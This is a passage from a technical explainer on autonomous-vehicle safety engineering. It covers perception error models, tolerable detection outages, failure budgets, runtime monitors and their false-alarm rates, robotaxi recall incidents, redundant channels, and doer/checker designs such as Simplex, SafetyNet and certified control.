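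Hawasly and colleagues distinguish models built from engineering knowledge, from real data and from simulated data. Their example based on real data is a 2018 sensor model by Zec, Mohammadiha and Schliep, which uses an autoregressive hidden Markov model. In a hidden Markov model, the sensor moves between states that can't be observed directly, such as a good and a poor view of the road, and each state has its own pattern of errors. In an autoregressive one, each output also depends partly on earlier outputs, so errors can persist from frame to frame.

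At Five, a British developer of self-driving software, Hawasly and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate lidar detectors in the CARLA driving simulator. They report that using the network greatly reduced computation while preserving the simulation's accuracy, both in the perception scores and in how the vehicle drove. In one example, the detector misses a vehicle and a collision follows, and the network misses the same vehicle. Comparing the driving is a good test because a planner may respond differently to ten scattered misses than to ten in a row. But the lidar data also came from the simulator, so the result does not show that the network would reproduce the detector's errors on a real road.

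An error model also can't reproduce the effect of anything it doesn't receive as an input. If a network misses cars with reflective paint and the simulator supplies only positions and sizes, the model has to spread those misses randomly over all cars. The share of missed frames may be correct, but the simulated planner will rarely encounter a car that goes undetected all the way to the crash.

### Errors injected into a braking car

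In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) worked out which sequences of missed frames can cause a crash. STEAM is their model of how errors over time lead to dangerous behaviour, and MoSAFE is a method for deriving limits on those errors from the vehicle's motion. In their main example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary car 117.5 metres ahead. It brakes gently at 1 m/s² to stop five metres behind the other car, and can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. Whenever it stops detecting the other car, it stops braking and accelerates at up to 1 m/s² until it returns to its original speed.

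A single interruption in braking can provably cause a crash at least as severe as several interruptions with the same total length. For example, two interruptions totalling four seconds led to an impact at 6 metres a second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. Engineers can therefore set a limit on the total time without braking, regardless of how the interruptions are arranged.

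| Total time without braking | Worst possible crash |
|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Up to 5.3 m/s, class S0 (no injuries) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | Up to 7.8 m/s, class S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | Up to 10.3 m/s, class S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | Up to 15 m/s, class S3 |

The severity classes are conservative because Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume that the car's speed changes by the full impact speed in the crash. If both cars weigh the same, the real change is about half the impact speed.

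The limit is only 1.97 seconds because the car can lose the obstacle late in its approach. According to the equations of motion, the worst moment for this is when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres a second and is eight metres from the obstacle. If it then speeds up again, a two-second outage is enough to cause a collision, although a gentle one. An outage at the start, with the car at 54 km/h and more than 100 metres to go, could last 6.9 seconds if the car braked fully as soon as it found the obstacle. The motorway formula above covers only an obstacle that the network misses from the start, so it can overstate the tolerable time for one that the network finds and then loses.

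The limit also depends on what the car does during the outage. If it held its speed instead of accelerating, the same equations would allow an outage of almost three seconds. If it continued to brake towards the last known position of the obstacle, the outage would do no harm in this scenario. Engineers who can't shorten the outages may still be able to make them less dangerous by changing how the car behaves during them.

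Most systems already have some memory of this kind in the tracker, the software that links detections from successive frames. The tracker in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's test system can bridge nine missed frames before it drops an object. In the Markov example, such a tracker would hide every run of nine or fewer missed frames and leave only the 14 longer runs an hour, each shortened by nine frames. A tracker cannot help with an obstacle that the network has never detected. It also makes false alarms last longer, which can be dangerous on a motorway if the car behind is following closely.

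Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested their calculation on a complete self-driving software system in a detailed simulator. They removed the obstacle from the detector's output for a number of consecutive frames, at the moment their model had identified as worst, and repeated each test 100 times. No runs ended in a collision with 23 missing frames, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. Their model had predicted that up to 16 frames would be safe. The prediction was too strict mainly because the real software accelerated less during the outage than the model assumed.

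They use this test to derive a requirement for the detector. The car stops within 56 frames without an interruption, so engineers should limit the probability of 24 or more misses in any 56 consecutive frames. This limit reflects the danger much better than an average error rate does, and engineers can check it without driving the whole vehicle. But even after 100 runs without a collision, the collision probability could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, so allowing 23 misses leaves little margin.

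Whether a detector meets this requirement depends heavily on the choice of error model. In the two-state chain, with 1% of frames missed and a continuation probability of 0.9, about one approach in 270 would contain a run of 24 or more misses. Not all of these would end in a crash, since the run would also have to come at a bad moment. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector could miss 10% of frames and still violate the limit in only about two approaches in ten billion.

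Duration matters more for some types of error than for others. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also had the car brake at only half the required strength throughout its approach to an obstacle. The car braked harder as it detected the obstacle getting closer, so it overshot its stopping point by less than two metres, which was within the planned gap of five metres. A car that fails to detect the obstacle for two seconds can't make this correction until it detects the obstacle again.

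### A model in which duration made no difference

The hazard model that Popov and colleagues published in 2022 seems to contradict all this. They varied the average time that perception overlooks a hazard from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, and the accident probability curves coincided. Delays ten times as long made no visible difference either. They conclude that engineers need only a rough estimate of this delay.

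But the result follows from the model's structure. When an overlooked hazard ends, an accident follows directly with a fixed probability of between one and five in 100,000. In at least 99% of cases the vehicle instead recognises the hazard late, and an accident then follows with another fixed probability. Neither probability depends on how long perception overlooked the hazard, so in the model a delay of half a minute is no more dangerous than one of half a second. The length of the delay affects only how soon the next hazard can begin, which makes practically no difference to the total when one hazard in 10,000 is overlooked.

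The durations also appear to be wrong. Popov and colleagues measured them in frames of the Lyft recordings, assumed averages of 20, 40 and 80 frames, and converted these to rates of 4,500, 2,250 and 1,125 per hour. A rate of 4,500 per hour means an average of 0.8 seconds, which equals 20 frames only at 25 frames a second. Popov and colleagues give that frame rate for HighD, the drone recordings of motorway traffic, but Oboril and colleagues report only five frames a second for the Lyft recordings. If the two teams, which share members, used the Lyft recordings in the same way, the durations were five times as long as the model assumed.

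The mistake did not affect the published curves, because the model does not include duration, but it would matter in a model with a tolerable time. The table below shows how many delays would exceed the 1.4 seconds of the motorway example if they follow an exponential distribution, as Popov and colleagues assume.

| Average delay in frames | Average at 25 frames a second | Share above 1.4 s | Average at 5 frames a second | Share above 1.4 s |
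|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 s | 17% | 4 s | 70% |
| 40 | 1.6 s | 42% | 8 s | 84% |
| 80 | 3.2 s | 65% | 16 s | 92% |

With the original conversion, the share of delays that are dangerous almost quadruples from the shortest average delay to the longest. At five frames a second, most delays are dangerous even at the shortest average. The corrected averages are also hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that the vehicle eventually recognises at least 99% of hazards. The hazards in HighD last only about four seconds on average, so if perception missed them for an average of eight or 16 seconds, most would be over before the vehicle recognised them.

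Popov and colleagues' finding is therefore not evidence that duration is unimportant. They could test whether duration matters by making the accident probability rise with the length of the delay, but they would need data on how it rises.

### An officer hidden from view

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi crashed at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a news article on the company's recall 26E087, reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions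 before the officer was "temporarily obstructed".

Perception may have made no errors in this case. The officer and the other vehicle were both out of sight, so a test that compares the list of visible objects with the truth could have found no mistakes. But the car lost the information that it had to wait. It was stationary at the time, and if it had remained stationary, it would not have driven into the other vehicle's path, however long the officer was hidden. The outage became dangerous because the car treated the missing signal as permission to go, much as Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulated car speeds up when it loses the obstacle.

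A longer memory would probably have prevented the crash, but the right length is hard to choose. A tracker can drop a car after nine missed frames because a real car will normally reappear by then. An order to stop remains valid until an officer changes it, even if a lorry blocks the view for a minute. But a robotaxi that waits indefinitely for an officer who has left will block the intersection. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, six months after the crash, and Rivers reports that the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

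## How is a failure noticed, and how does the vehicle recover?

A failure does no harm if, within the tolerable outage time, the component corrects itself or another part of the vehicle detects the wrong output and responds. In a failure budget, engineers trace a failure from its onset through detection, decision and reaction to the return to service, and give each step a duration and a probability of success.

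### One failure, step by step

Suppose the perception network misses a stationary car on a dry motorway at 130 km/h. By the earlier calculation, the vehicle has 1.4 seconds to correct the error or hand over to a system that brakes. The values in the table are invented.

| Step | What happens | Duration | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor flags the output as wrong | 0.3 s | 95% |
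| Decision | The vehicle confirms the alarm and selects a response | 0.1 s | 99.9% |
| Reaction | A fallback takes control | 0.2 s | 99.8% |
| Stop | The fallback brakes to a standstill | 5 s | 99.9% |

The fallback has control after 0.6 seconds, well within the limit. The vehicle returns to service once a self-test or a person clears it. This may take minutes, but the delay no longer affects how the vehicle responds to this obstacle.

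If the network fails like this once in 100 hours, it fails 10,000 times in a million hours. The monitor misses 500 of these failures and detects 9,500, of which the three later steps together fail to handle 38. Undetected failures therefore make up 93% of the 538 that the vehicle does not handle. A perfect fallback would reduce the total only to 500, while a monitor that missed half as many failures would reduce it to about 290.

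An alarm that comes too late to prevent a collision counts as a missed alarm. In *Dual Stress* (2026), 316 of 2,000 simulated navigation scenarios ended in a collision, and in 78 of those, neither of two kinds of alarm came in time. All 78 produced an alarm, but the earliest typically came 0.05 seconds too late for braking to prevent the collision. Both kinds were set to a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a more sensitive setting might have triggered an alarm in time.

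Developers sometimes delay alarms to reduce false ones. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good frames raises about 360 false alarms an hour. If the vehicle reacts only to three flagged frames in a row, and the monitor's errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one in 28 hours. But this rule can suppress a correct warning. In a simulated encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), the planner's uncertainty did not stay high for the three consecutive updates that the monitor required, and the vehicle hit a pedestrian.

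The effects of an error can also outlast the error. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated motorway driving in which the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. An engineer who measures outages only at the detector's output would miss that delay.

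### How monitors of learned components work

A hardware monitor can check for a voltage outside its range or a signal that has stopped, but a network that misses a pedestrian still delivers a well-formed list of objects on time, so its monitor needs other evidence. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they examine the network's inputs, its internal activations (the values its neurons take for a given input) or its outputs. It concludes that no single monitor covers every risk.

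The simplest monitors use the confidence score that a detector attaches to each object. A low score can indicate an error, but networks often give high scores to wrong answers, particularly on unfamiliar inputs. A missed object may also produce no detection, which leaves no score to check.

Novelty detection compares the current input with the training data. In one method that Schotschneider and colleagues describe, developers record the range of values that each neuron took during training, and the monitor raises an alarm when a neuron's value falls outside its range. This works to the extent that unfamiliar inputs cause the network's errors. The monitor can miss the errors that networks make on some ordinary images, and it can raise false alarms on the many unfamiliar images that they get right.

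Other monitors check for consistency across frames and sensors. If a detector finds a pedestrian in nine frames out of ten, the pedestrian was probably there in the tenth as well. If the lidar measures a solid object where the camera detects only empty road, one of them is wrong. Neither check helps when every sensor misses the object in every frame.

Physical plausibility checks use facts that hold for any scene. For example, a car that appears to jump ten metres between frames a tenth of a second apart would have to be travelling at 360 km/h. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes a check that calculates the area the vehicle needs for braking from its speed and steering angle, then uses lidar to see whether anything is in that area. The check does not have to recognise the object, so it can detect a pedestrian whom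 a trained detector misses. A second check rejects camera images that are not sharp enough.

### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for a lidar detector. The monitor summarises the detector's activations over four frames and estimates whether the detector has just missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle. The detector missed at least one such road user in 15% of test frames (918 of 6,019).

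Engineers can adjust such a monitor's sensitivity by moving its alarm threshold. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the share of bad frames.

| Bad frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the most sensitive of these settings, an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 4%. A vehicle that braked at every alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor only as one source of evidence among several.

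Yatbaz and colleagues compare monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their best monitor reached 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor without earlier frames, so the earlier frames added little. A monitor based on the detector's confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. They suspect that crowded frames are the cause, since these contain more objects to miss and more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

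A camera monitor by Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the frames with errors, depending on the detector and the dataset. The 3% looks excellent, but a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would miss nothing at all, and Keser and Knoll do not report false-alarm rates. Their AUROC for that case, 0.716, does set a lower limit. AUROC is also the average share of bad frames caught over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. If the monitor catches 97% at a false-alarm rate f, it catches at least 97% at every higher rate, so

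0.716 ≥ 0.97 · (1 − f)

This gives an f of at least 0.26, so the monitor raises a false alarm on at least a quarter of the good frames, and probably more.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a monitor that predicts when a detector has missed people in general photographs. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose image network and rejects the photograph if the two do not match. Its threshold was set to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of people in all the photographs and 84.5% in those the monitor accepted. Three novelty detectors, which flag unusual images, raised the share to only 65.1–65.5% at the same setting, which suggests that most misses occurred in photographs that were not unusual.

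The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in photographs that the monitor accepted. After monitoring, it found on average only 34.2% of people across six sets of unfamiliar images, but these included cartoons and tattoos, which matter little on the road. It found 71.4% of people in images with rain, snow or fog.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) measures how much monitors reduce availability. In its scenario, a car approaches a stopped car, and failing to detect the stopped car is hazardous. A neural-network monitor that used conditions such as weather and image contrast caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of all frames. The paper's proposed monitor raised false alarms on only 3%. Its measured safety gain on hazardous misses was zero, although the paper presents it as an improvement in safety. The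 test contained only about a dozen hazardous frames, too few to rank the monitors reliably.

Monitors of planners have similar problems. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a planner that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path, using monitors that check whether the path contradicts the reasoning. Some monitors flagged five or six of the nine unsafe paths, but also flagged 28 to 44 of the 91 safe ones. Such monitors can't detect an unsafe path that agrees with unsafe reasoning, because there is no contradiction between them.

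In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that used a planner's internal features scored 0.526, while one that used the vehicle's own motion, the planned path and the navigation command scored 0.924. The tests counted a plan as a failure if it differed too much from what a human driver did. Differences in heading occur mostly in turns, so the navigation command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795. A monitor can therefore score well by recognising turns, even if it cannot tell which turns are planned badly.

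These results suggest that the 95% in the opening example is optimistic. The monitors that caught 95% of bad frames had false-alarm rates too high for any vehicle to tolerate. However, most of the tests scored single frames, and a monitor has several chances to catch a failure that lasts several frames.

### A taxiing aircraft with a guarded network

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated how a network's errors and a monitor together affect a whole system. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera image of a taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A controller steers the aircraft using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

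Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They sorted 11,108 labelled images into five classes of position and three of heading, and counted how often the network confused one class with another. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified it as straight in 67.5% of images, as turned left in 30.4% and as turned right in 2.1%. They built a Markov model from these probabilities and simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion, and used a program to calculate from it the probability that the aircraft would end up more than 8 metres from the centre line or more than 35 degrees off its heading.

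A run-time guard checks each image against a set of rules extracted from the network's neuron values in cases where the network was badly wrong. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system aborts.

The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. According to the published counts, the network had misclassified the heading in 1,143 of the 1,983 rejected images and classified it correctly in the other 840. The guard therefore caught 34% of the heading errors and raised false alarms on 11% of the images whose heading was classified correctly.

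Even this weak guard lowered the calculated probability of both kinds of accident, and the probability of aborting was very small. The guard can help in the model because the aircraft only has to take another image after a false alarm, whereas a car at motorway speed has much less time to do so.

If images are independent, a system allowed ten attempts aborts with a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million, at each step. But if a wet surface makes the guard reject one image, the guard will probably reject the next nine as well. The network's own errors can also persist, for example if they are caused by lighting that does not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, and leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

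### Which recoveries help against a persistent failure?

A persistent failure repeats from frame to frame because the input that causes it hardly changes. In a road test reported in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a person partly hid a stop sign as a car approached at 25 miles an hour, and all the perception models failed to detect the sign. Processing another frame did not correct the error, and a monitor that checks for disagreement between models would have missed it.

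The times in the table are rough and assume ten frames a second.

| Recovery | Time needed | Effect on a persistent failure |
|---|---|---|
| The next frame is right | 0.1 s | None, because the next frame is wrong too |
| The tracker bridges the gap | Up to 0.9 s | Postpones it, if the network detected the object earlier |
| A fallback takes over | 0.2 s after detection | Ends it, if the fallback does not make the same error |
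| The vehicle stops | Several seconds | Limits the harm, but the error may continue |
| A remote person advises | Seconds to minutes | Ends it for this vehicle, if the person can see the problem |

The first two recoveries need no monitor and deal with most short errors. The other three usually start only after something has detected the failure. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes a BMW design with two channels, in which the switching logic must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds. The vehicle also asks the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it performs an emergency manoeuvre such as slowing down. But the logic reacts to electrical and electronic failures, which it detects when a channel reports a fault or goes silent. A channel whose neural network has missed a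 pedestrian keeps running and reports no fault, so the switch would not begin without a further monitor.

Stopping can leave a persistent failure unresolved, because the stopped vehicle keeps receiving almost the same image of the scene that confused it. If it were moving, it would get new views, one of which might resolve the error. The stopped vehicle may be safe but unable to resume on its own, which is one reason operators employ remote assistants.

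In the design by Aniculaesei and colleagues, only a human safety driver can release an emergency stop. This keeps a faulty system from restarting itself, but every false alarm also leaves a vehicle stopped until a person is free to release it. None of the recoveries removes the cause of the failure, so the next vehicle to meet the same scene is likely to fail in the same way.

### When recovery causes the harm

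A vehicle that cannot continue its trip performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition. It may brake in its lane, pull over to the kerb or drive on slowly to a safer place. Stopping in the lane is quick and needs little perception, but leaves the vehicle blocking traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the vehicle must detect what is beside, in front of and underneath it when its perception may have just failed.

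On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, a standard response to a minor collision, and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about six metres. In its recall filing that November, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was.

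Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or about once every 330,000 to 3.3 million hours at 30 miles an hour. If a vehicle's target is one severe crash per million hours, this flaw in the recovery alone would use between about a third of the budget and three times the budget.

Recovery therefore needs its own entry in the budget. Let λ be the rate of failures, p the probability that the vehicle handles a failure in time, and φ the rate of false alarms. Let c be the probability that an unhandled failure leads to a crash, and h the probability that a recovery manoeuvre causes one. Then

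crash rate = λ(1 − p)·c + (λp + φ)·h

Suppose the network fails once in 100 hours, one unhandled failure in five leads to a crash, and one recovery in 100,000 causes a crash. The table compares two hypothetical settings of the same monitor.

| Failures handled | False alarms per hour | Crashes from unhandled failures, per million hours | Crashes from recoveries, per million hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
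| 95% | 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 99% | 20 | 20 | 200 | 220 |

The more sensitive setting handles more failures but doubles the number of crashes. Engineers can make the vehicle respond more gently to doubtful alarms, for example by slowing slightly, so that h is smaller for the many false alarms than it would be if the vehicle came to a full stop.

### When many vehicles need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak (Fortune, 2025) and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check, according to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a human performs this check. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests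 came in a concentrated spike and created a backlog. Some vehicles waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

This could happen without any vehicle malfunctioning. Each vehicle followed a cautious rule that had worked during smaller outages, but together they requested more help than the company could give. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the following calculation uses invented numbers.

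Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds on average to answer a request. Together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives these average waits before an assistant is free.

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50% | 0.2 seconds |
| 900 | 75% | 4 seconds |
| 1,080 | 90% | 20 seconds |
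| 1,188 | 99% | 5 minutes |
| 1,800 | 150% | No stable value |

As demand rises, the wait grows slowly at first and then steeply. At 1,800 requests an hour, the queue grows by 600 an hour, so a vehicle that requests help after one hour waits 30 minutes, whereas a budget based on an ordinary day would list a recovery time of 30 seconds. If demand then falls to 600 requests an hour, the assistants need another hour to clear the queue. In practice the queue has a limit, because waiting vehicles send no new requests.

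Stopped vehicles can also slow one another's recovery. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment noting that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may have to move one vehicle before another can leave, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, directed its fleet to pull over and park, and returned the vehicles to their depots in waves.

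Waymo is now giving its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In the example, reducing the surge from 1,800 to 900 requests would shorten the average wait to four seconds without adding assistants. However, people would check fewer crossings, and the reduction in safety depends on how often those checks had stopped a vehicle from making a mistake. Waymo's logs are the most likely source of that figure.

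## How is a safe vehicle built around components that fail often?

Engineers can build a safe vehicle from components that fail often by arranging them so that a crash requires at least two to fail at the same time. Simultaneous failures are far less common than individual ones. Engineers also have to decide which components can overrule others and how many needless stops to accept.

### How often two channels are out together

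Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel both look for obstacles, and the vehicle is in danger only while both are out. The camera channel fails λ₁ times an hour and stays out for d₁ hours on average, and the radar channel fails λ₂ times an hour and stays out for d₂ hours. An overlap begins when one channel fails while the other is already out. The radar is out for a fraction of about λ₂d₂ of the time, so the camera fails during a radar outage λ₁ · λ₂d₂ times an hour. By the same reasoning, the radar fails during a camera outage λ₂ · λ₁d₁ times an hour. Adding the two gives

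overlaps per hour = λ₁λ₂(d₁ + d₂)

The formula holds if the channels fail independently and each is out for only a small share of the time. If each fails once an hour for one second, the two outages add up to 2 seconds, or 1/1,800 of an hour, so the channels are out together about once in 1,800 hours. With ten-second outages, this happens once in 180 hours.

Longer outages also make each overlap longer. Both channels are out at once for a fraction λ₁d₁ · λ₂d₂ of the time, and dividing this by the rate of overlaps gives an average overlap of d₁d₂/(d₁ + d₂). That is half a second for one-second outages and five seconds for ten-second outages. By the earlier calculation, a car at 130 km/h on a dry motorway can tolerate 1.4 seconds without detecting an obstacle. The last column of the table counts only overlaps longer than 1.4 seconds, assuming that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution.

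| Failures per hour, each channel | Average outage | Hours between overlaps | Hours between overlaps above 1.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 180 | 240 |
| 1 | 1 s | 1,800 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 s | 7,200 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 3,600 | 970,000 |

If two components each fail once an hour, for one second on average, halving both failure rates makes their outages overlap a quarter as often. Halving both average outage lengths instead only halves the number of overlaps, but it makes dangerous overlaps about 33 times rarer. Shortening outages can therefore improve safety as much as preventing them, and sometimes far more. The advantage shrinks if a few outages have a persistent cause and last much longer than the exponential distribution predicts.

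Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each need only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a system that merges the sensor data first would need hundreds of millions. Multiplying 10,000 hours by 10,000 hours gives 100 million, but by the overlap formula, that is the time between overlaps only if outages last half an hour on average. With one-second outages it would be 180 billion hours, so Mobileye's estimate is conservative for short outages if the channels fail independently.

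### A complex channel checked by a simple one

Two equally capable channels are expensive, so engineers often pair a complex channel with a much simpler one. In this doer/checker design, the complex channel (the doer) proposes an action, and the simple channel (the checker) approves or blocks it. The doer may fail often, but the checker has to catch nearly every dangerous proposal without blocking many good ones. The vehicle also needs a safe action to replace whatever the checker blocks.

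Simplex is the best-known design of this kind. As Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe it in *Certified Control*, two controllers run in parallel. The complex one normally drives and may contain neural networks, while engineers build the simple one with conservative methods that they can verify. The engineers define a safe region of states that excludes collisions. Inside it is a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the vehicle safe. The simple controller takes over when the vehicle reaches the edge of the recovery region. The Boeing 777 similarly has a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

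A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h on a dry road needs 99.5 metres to respond and brake, so the edge of the recovery region is 99.5 metres from the obstacle. If switching controllers takes another 0.2 seconds, the edge moves out to about 107 metres. The complex controller is unrestricted beyond that distance.

This only works if the vehicle knows where the obstacle is. Chow and colleagues point out that Simplex duplicates the controller but not perception, so both controllers act on the same description of the road. If a neural network misses the obstacle, the vehicle appears to be well inside the recovery region and never switches controllers. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) adds that nobody had yet built a simple controller that could perform every driving function without essentially copying the complex system.

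A checker can also fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists several ways this can happen, including an inadequately validated confidence measure, performance that falls short of the checker's requirements, and a common cause of failure such as a shared GPS signal.

### The SafetyNet experiment

An early road test of a checked neural planner came from Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a network on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based layer then checked each path the network proposed:

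- Could the vehicle physically follow the path, given its limits on acceleration, braking and steering?
- Would it run a red light or stop sign, violate a right of way or leave the road?
- Would it touch another road user's predicted position, or come too close in distance or time?

If a path failed any check, the layer generated simple alternatives that followed the lane, such as keeping a constant speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these and chose the acceptable one closest to the network's original path.

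Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recordings that they had not used for training.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | Network with fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The simulator classed the vehicle as passive when it was behind the human-driven vehicle in the recording and more than 5 metres a second slower. Vitelli and colleagues regard the increase in passive behaviour as a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions. The simulation probably understates the risk of passive driving, because the other vehicles could brake to avoid a collision, and on a real road some drivers might not brake in time for an unexpectedly slow car.

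Even with the fallback, the vehicle had a collision about every 217 miles, or every seven hours at 30 miles an hour. The count includes passing within 5 centimetres of anything, so many may have been harmless, but the rate is still much too high for a driverless vehicle. In one failure, the network had steered close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance. The 95% figure also covers only planning errors, because the simulation took its objects from the recorded output of perception and so left out any object that perception had missed.

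Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control 7.9% of the time. A fallback that drives this much is more than an emergency system, so the failure budget needs to include its failure rate too.

### Can a checker be too simple to judge?

SafetyNet's checker is simple because it leaves perception to the rest of the vehicle. Chow and colleagues considered giving a checker its own simplified perception but concluded that this would not work. They want a checker to be verifiable, honest and sound. A verifiable checker is small enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively. An honest checker intervenes only when there is real danger. A sound checker keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

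Soundness, honesty and verifiability are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that never lets the car move is sound, and one that never intervenes is honest. But a checker that is both sound and honest has to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones, and the sophisticated perception this takes makes the checker impossible to verify. Chow and colleagues give automatic emergency braking and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as examples. Automatic emergency braking uses radar to decide when a car ahead is critically close, but it is not sound because it may brake too late to avoid the collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both sound and honest, but it is not verifiable because it depends on the car's full perception.

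Snow makes it difficult to keep a checker simple, because lidar pulses reflect off snowflakes as well as off vehicles. If the checker brakes only when at least 10% of the lidar points come from nearby, it can miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer than 10%. If engineers lower the threshold enough to detect the motorcycle, the checker may brake for snow. Filtering out the snow would help, but it would add the complexity that the engineers wanted to avoid.

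Chow and colleagues' reply is certified control, which exploits the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main system has to prove that its proposed action is safe, and the checker examines only the proof:

1. The main system decides to continue straight ahead. It filters out the snow with whatever algorithm it likes and selects lidar points that show a clear path.
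2. It sends the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and the selected points. The lidar has signed each point cryptographically, so the main system cannot invent one.
3. The checker tests whether the points cover the whole lane and whether any gap between them is wide enough to hide an obstacle.
4. If the certificate passes, the car continues. If not, the checker blocks the action.

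The method works because a lidar point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the light on its way to that point and back. If the main system misclassifies a branch as snow and discards the branch's points, the certificate has a gap and the checker rejects it.

Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale racecar. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the checker correctly accepted the certificate. Then they made the main system wrongly discard the points on some plastic cables representing fallen branches, and the checker rejected the certificate. The checker had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the part of the main system that filtered the snow and built the certificate.

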